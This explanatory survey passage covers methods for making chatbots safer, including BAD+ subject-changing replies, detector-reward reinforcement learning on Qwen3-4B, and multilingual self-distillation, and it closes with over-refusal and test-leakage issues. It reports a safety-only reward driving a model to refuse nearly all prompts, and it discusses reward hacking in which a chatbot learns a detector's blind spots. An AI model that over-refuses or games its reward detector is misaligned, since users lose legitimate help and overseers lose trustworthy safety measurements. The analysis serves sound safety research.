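CREST's results on the two culturally specific tests suggest that unfamiliar content can be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar language. The larger CREST model has an F1 of 81.8 on IndicSafe, a set written in Indian languages, only three points below its score on an English translation of the same set. But it scores 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, which tests knowledge of local norms. WalledGuard, a detector trained only for English, scores higher on that test, at 67.4, so covering more languages does not seem to be enough.

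Most of these studies judge single prompts or comments, so context-sensitive replies are largely untested. The exchange with the drunk driver would probably still read as unsafe after translation, since driving after six beers is dangerous anywhere. A sarcastic reply that sounds polite in English might lose its sarcasm, and a translator would need to see the whole exchange to preserve it.

A team with a limited budget could therefore translate pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and pay local people to collect and label insults, slang and political material. It should also have them label a random sample of real local messages, including some that existing detectors classify as safe. Otherwise, it may never find harms that both the translated data and the detectors miss.

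## Does training on these datasets make conversational models safer?

Training on adversarial contexts made models give fewer unsafe replies in every experiment described here. The side effects depend mostly on whether developers pair those contexts with written replies, rewards or another model's judgements. These side effects matter because a chatbot that refused every request would pass most safety tests.

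### The BAD+ experiment

Zhang and colleagues built BAD+ in 2022 and then used it to train DialoGPT further. They paired each adversarial context with a reply that changes the subject, such as an offer to talk about Hollywood. Xu and colleagues had used similar replies in their filter for BAD, but their system needed a classifier to detect the unsafe message first. Zhang and colleagues wanted the chatbot to learn to change the subject without a classifier.

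A program made the replies by putting one of 746 harmless topics into a fixed sentence. The training data also included ordinary conversations so that the chatbot would still respond normally to ordinary messages.

One comparison used two copies of DialoGPT. The first was trained on 1,200 highly inductive contexts (those with an induction success rate of at least 50%) and the second on 1,200 weakly inductive ones, each along with about 11,000 ordinary exchanges. The test set had 1,200 contexts of each kind, spread evenly over the 12 categories, and each copy generated ten replies to every context. The table shows the share of replies that the classifiers labeled unsafe.

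| Contexts used in training | Highly inductive test contexts | Weakly inductive test contexts | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 69.9% | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| Weakly inductive | 28.2% | 13.1% | 20.7% |
| Highly inductive | 21.3% | 13.5% | 17.4% |

Training on adversarial contexts of either kind produced most of the improvement. Choosing highly inductive contexts lowered the overall rate by only another 3.3 percentage points, all of it on the harder half of the test. This gain is still useful because both training sets were the same size.

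The team also compared BAD+ with BAD, using training sets of 1,200 to 120,000 examples. BAD was large enough only for the two smallest sizes, 1,200 and 12,000. At the same size, training on BAD+ led to fewer unsafe replies than training on BAD, and larger BAD+ sets reduced them further.

The advantage of BAD+ was clearly larger in the five categories where BAD had the least data: profanity, drugs, religion, medical and NSFW. BAD had fewer than 100 medical contexts for training, so the team had to fill the rest of that category's share with contexts from other categories. Category control was useful here because it had supplied thousands of medical contexts.

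### Why changing the subject can fail the user

In one published BAD+ context, a user wishes to die by suicide and asks for help. Perspective would almost certainly pass a reply offering to talk about Hollywood, because it contains no insult or threat, and the BAD classifier mainly detects offensive language. But the reply would give the user no support. The same reply to the drunk driver would do nothing to stop him from driving home. Under DiaSafety's categories, both replies would count as Risk Ignorance.

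The classifiers measured a narrower kind of safety than the word suggests. The team had also used them to build the training data, sorting contexts by induction success rate and choosing topics by Perspective's toxicity scores. As a result, the chatbot learned to write text that one of the classifiers used to evaluate it had already rated as safe.

The classifiers were 86% accurate in a manual check, but that check covered replies from chatbots without this training, so it does not establish whether the training makes chatbots safer. A fairer evaluation would have people read replies from before and after training and mark separately whether each was harmful and whether it dealt with the user's problem.

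The training only partly worked, even as measured by the unsafe rate. If DialoGPT had changed the subject every time, that rate should have been close to zero, so the model must often have replied in some other way. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the model changed the subject when a user's message was harmless.

### Using a detector as the reward

Writing a good reply to every adversarial context takes far more work than filling in a template. Reinforcement learning avoids this work because it requires adversarial prompts and a detector, but no example replies. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the detector scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

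Qwen Team tried this on Qwen3-4B, a chat model that can write out its reasoning before answering or answer directly. Qwen3Guard-4B supplied the safety verdicts. The prompts were harmful requests, some plain and some adversarial, from the training set of WildJailbreak, a public dataset.

Qwen3-4B first wrote eight replies to each prompt. The team discarded prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, since those replies didn't differ in safety. This left about 13,700 examples for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it.

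The simpler of two rewards gave 1 point if the detector labelled both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise, including when either was labelled "controversial". Because a refusal is nearly always safe, the model could nearly always score 1 by refusing everything.

The second reward, which the team calls hybrid, added a penalty for refusing and a score $h$ from another model that rates helpfulness:

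$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three replies to the drunk driver each have a helpfulness score of 2. "Have a safe trip" receives a reward of −10 if the detector flags the danger, a refusal to discuss driving receives −5, and advice to leave the car and call a taxi receives the full 2. The reward therefore favours safe replies that also help the user, which changing the subject rarely does.

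In the table, the first number in each cell is for direct answers and the second is for answers after reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Before training | Safety reward only | Hybrid reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe replies, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5 / 43.8 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 86.5 / 83.4 |
| Safe replies, judged by WildGuard | 64.7 / 59.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.1 / 97.4 |
| Refusals | 12.9 / 6.5 | 96.6 / 95.2 | 5.3 / 6.2 |
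| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness | 9.5 / 13.7 | 8.5 / 11.7 | 10.7 / 16.6 |

With the safety reward alone, the model learned to refuse almost everything. The hybrid reward made the model much safer without increasing refusals, and slightly more helpful on general tasks.

The refusal figures are hard to interpret because the test has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and Qwen Team does not state whether the rate covers all of them or only the harmful ones. If it covers all 2,210, a rate of 96.6% means the model refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, or 64%. If it covers only the harmful ones, it is not evidence of over-refusal, since many of those refusals would have been appropriate. The experiment also has no separate results for Chinese.

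### When the chatbot learns the detector's mistakes

A detector has more influence as a reward than as a filter, because the chatbot is trained to get past it. If the detector misses a certain kind of harmful reply, training can make such replies more common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the measured reward while undermining the goal behind it. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that training a model to write attacks can cause reward hacking when Qwen3Guard's verdict is the only reward.

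Qwen Team sensibly used two other models to grade the final chatbot, but their results differ. WildGuard classified 1.9% of the chatbot's replies as unsafe after hybrid training for direct answers, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. These rates are 95% and 74% lower, respectively, than before the training.

The chatbot may have learned to avoid mainly the unsafe content that detectors such as Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flag. Alternatively, the remaining replies may be borderline cases that Qwen3-235B grades more strictly. Human labels for a few hundred replies on which the graders disagree would help to decide between these explanations. Either way, the hybrid model is much safer than the original, but calling it "98% safe" is too confident.

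Using a detector to train a Chinese chatbot is riskiest for harms that the detector classifies poorly. If it misclassifies condemnations of prejudice as insults, as COLD's detector did, the chatbot would learn to avoid discussing discrimination. The chatbot could still answer requests disguised with homophones if the detector misses them.

### Learning from questions alone

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that relies on safeguards the model already has, instead of written replies or a detector. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In self-distillation, both start as the same model, but the teacher gets more information.

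For a harmful question in Bengali, the student receives only the Bengali text, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. If the model identifies harmful questions better in English, the teacher is more likely to give a safe reply.

Training works as follows:

1. The student writes a reply to the question. (In another version of the method, the teacher writes it.)
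2. At each token, both models assign probabilities to every possible next token.
3. The program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Training moves the student towards the teacher, whose own parameters stay fixed.

For a question $x$, its English version $x^*$, the instruction $C$ and a reply $y$ of $L$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \tilde{w}_t\, D\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, x^*, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

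where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. $D$ is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The weight $\tilde{w}_t$ concentrates training on tokens where the teacher's confidence is high but the student gives the teacher's preferred token a low probability. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight before scaling is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the student's probability is 0.95, the weight is only 0.045. Words that determine whether the model refuses or complies will often get a high weight, unlike routine words.

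The team trained four models on XSafety questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The table shows the failure rate before and after training for the version in which the student writes the replies. GPT-4o graded the replies and also counted irrelevant or unreadable ones as failures.

| Model | English | Chinese | Average of ten languages |
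|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.3% → 1.6% | 4.1% → 1.0% | 20.3% → 5.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 13.7% → 1.0% | 6.3% → 0.3% | 21.7% → 10.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1.0% → 0.3% | 6.0% → 0.3% | 22.0% → 2.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.5% → 0.6% | 10.8% → 1.0% | 21.2% → 2.0% |

After training, each of the four models failed on at most three of the 315 Chinese prompts. The results also held on a second test of 500 prompts, with small exceptions. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B's failure rate in Chinese rose from 1.8% to 2.4%, which is three more prompts.

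Transfer from English cannot be the whole explanation, because both Qwen models were already safer in Chinese than in English, and their English results also improved. For an English question, the English version gives the teacher no new information, so the improvement in English must come mainly from the instruction to reason. A further experiment on Qwen-3-8B supports this, as the failure rate across the ten languages fell to 11.6% with the instruction alone but only to 15.6% with the English question alone. For LLaMA-3-8B, either one alone gave most of the benefit. Its failure rate fell to 8.0% with the instruction, 7.0% with the English question and 2.0% with both.

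Qin and colleagues also tried Chinese as the teacher's language for Qwen-3-8B. The average failure rate was 11.8%, slightly higher than with English, even though the original model had failed less often in Chinese. A developer therefore can't choose the teacher's language just by finding the one in which the original model fails least often.

The method cannot create safeguards in a model that has none, so it would have been of little use for DialoGPT. It also needs accurate translations of the questions. In Swahili, Qwen-3-8B still failed on 67.6% of prompts, mostly because it wrote unusable rather than harmful text.

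Human reviewers checked 1,956 of the graded replies and agreed with GPT-4o's grades more than 97% of the time. But they read English machine translations, so they could have missed allusions or sarcasm lost in translation.

### Does the training damage other abilities?

Training on these datasets can make conversational models safer, but the choice of training replies seems to matter a great deal. When Qin and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on safe replies written by GPT-4o, its failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 8.5%. However, its scores on MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, also fell, from 62.5% to 28.3% in English and from 51.2% to 21.9% in Chinese. With self-distillation instead, the Chinese score stayed at 51.2%.

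In French, the model trained on GPT-4o's replies scored 5%. Random guessing on these four-option questions would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers to many of them. It may still have had the knowledge, but users would not have got the answers they needed. The three other models lost less, so this kind of training can cause a drop this large but does not usually do so.

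Qwen-3-8B's score on primary-school maths problems in English rose from 51.6% to 84.0% after self-distillation, but training on harmful questions is unlikely to have improved its arithmetic. The original model may have lost marks because of how it presented its answers or because it ran out of space.

The losses were smaller in the Qwen Team's experiment. With reasoning turned on, training with the hybrid reward lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 55.9% to 51.2%, and its score on a mathematics competition from 65.6% to 63.5%. The team considers general ability preserved, which is fair for most of its tests but generous for GPQA.

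### Measuring over-refusal in Chinese and English

Tests of ability do not show whether a chatbot will explain how bomb disposal works or discuss regional prejudice. Qin and colleagues warn that their teacher model could refuse too many harmless requests, even though it gives few harmful replies. Developers can check for this only if they have harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Measured refusal rates depend on the source of those prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes MORBench, a multilingual set of harmless prompts selected because they are close to the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses. In English, LLaMA-2 models refused relatively few prompts from a more general pool but many more from MORBench, while DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate differed less between the two. As with failure rates on BAD+, refusal rates on such a set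 do not measure how often a chatbot refuses ordinary users.

Translated English prompts are also a poor test of over-refusal in Chinese because they lose double meanings such as that of "coke". *CSSBench* (2026) adds that sensitive topics differ between cultures. Its Chinese set includes prompts that people checked for harmless intent and natural wording. Translated prompts tend to miss areas such as indirect discussion of politics, where a chatbot trained to satisfy Chinese rules may well refuse too much.

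A model that refuses more often is not necessarily over-refusing. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports that refusals made up a larger share of MiniMax-M2.5's safe replies than of DeepSeek-V3.2's. But the questions were risky or adversarial, so many of those refusals may have been right. The paper states that these shares do not estimate over-refusal on normal requests.

A yes-or-no count also treats very different replies alike. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge with a five-point scale, from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. The second point covers replies that decline the exact request but offer a useful alternative. The paper also includes harmless prompts in training, with a reward that averages a helpfulness score and the judge's refusal verdict. Qwen Team's hybrid reward also discouraged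 refusals, but the team trained only on harmful prompts.

To compare refusal rates in Chinese and English fairly, testers would need to run harmless prompts, written by native speakers on matching topics, before and after safety training. Otherwise, a higher refusal rate in Chinese could mean only that the Chinese prompts looked more like harmful requests.

### Keeping test questions out of the training data

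A model can also appear safer because it has already seen the test. Suppose a chatbot fails on 20% of new prompts but on only 2% of prompts from its training data. If 30% of a test's prompts were in that data, the measured failure rate is

$$0.30 \times 2\% + 0.70 \times 20\% = 14.6\%$$

Removing exact copies does not fully separate training data from test data, because the datasets also contain many near-copies. For BAD+, the reverse model wrote contexts from three replies to the same original message. Zhang and colleagues do not report keeping such contexts together when they split the data for this experiment, so the chatbot may have been trained on near-copies of test contexts.

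The Qwen Team used separate training and test prompts, but both came from WildJailbreak. The result therefore shows that the chatbot can handle new examples of familiar attacks, which is easier than handling unfamiliar ones. Qin and colleagues trained on XSafety and tested on other datasets, which is stronger evidence.

Translation can also cause leakage, since an English question in the training data may appear in Chinese in the test set. When Qin and colleagues split XSafety into training and validation sets for one experiment, they kept all translations of a question in the same set. Anyone who builds a bilingual dataset should do the same.

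Overlap between training and test data is harder to spot when it comes from shared sources. XSafety was assembled from older safety datasets, and its seven ordinary scenarios and six kinds of adversarial instruction match the 13 published categories of SafetyPrompts. The two may well share prompts, so a developer who trains on XSafety should compare them before using SafetyPrompts as a test. A private set of prompts written after the training data was fixed would be a more reliable test.
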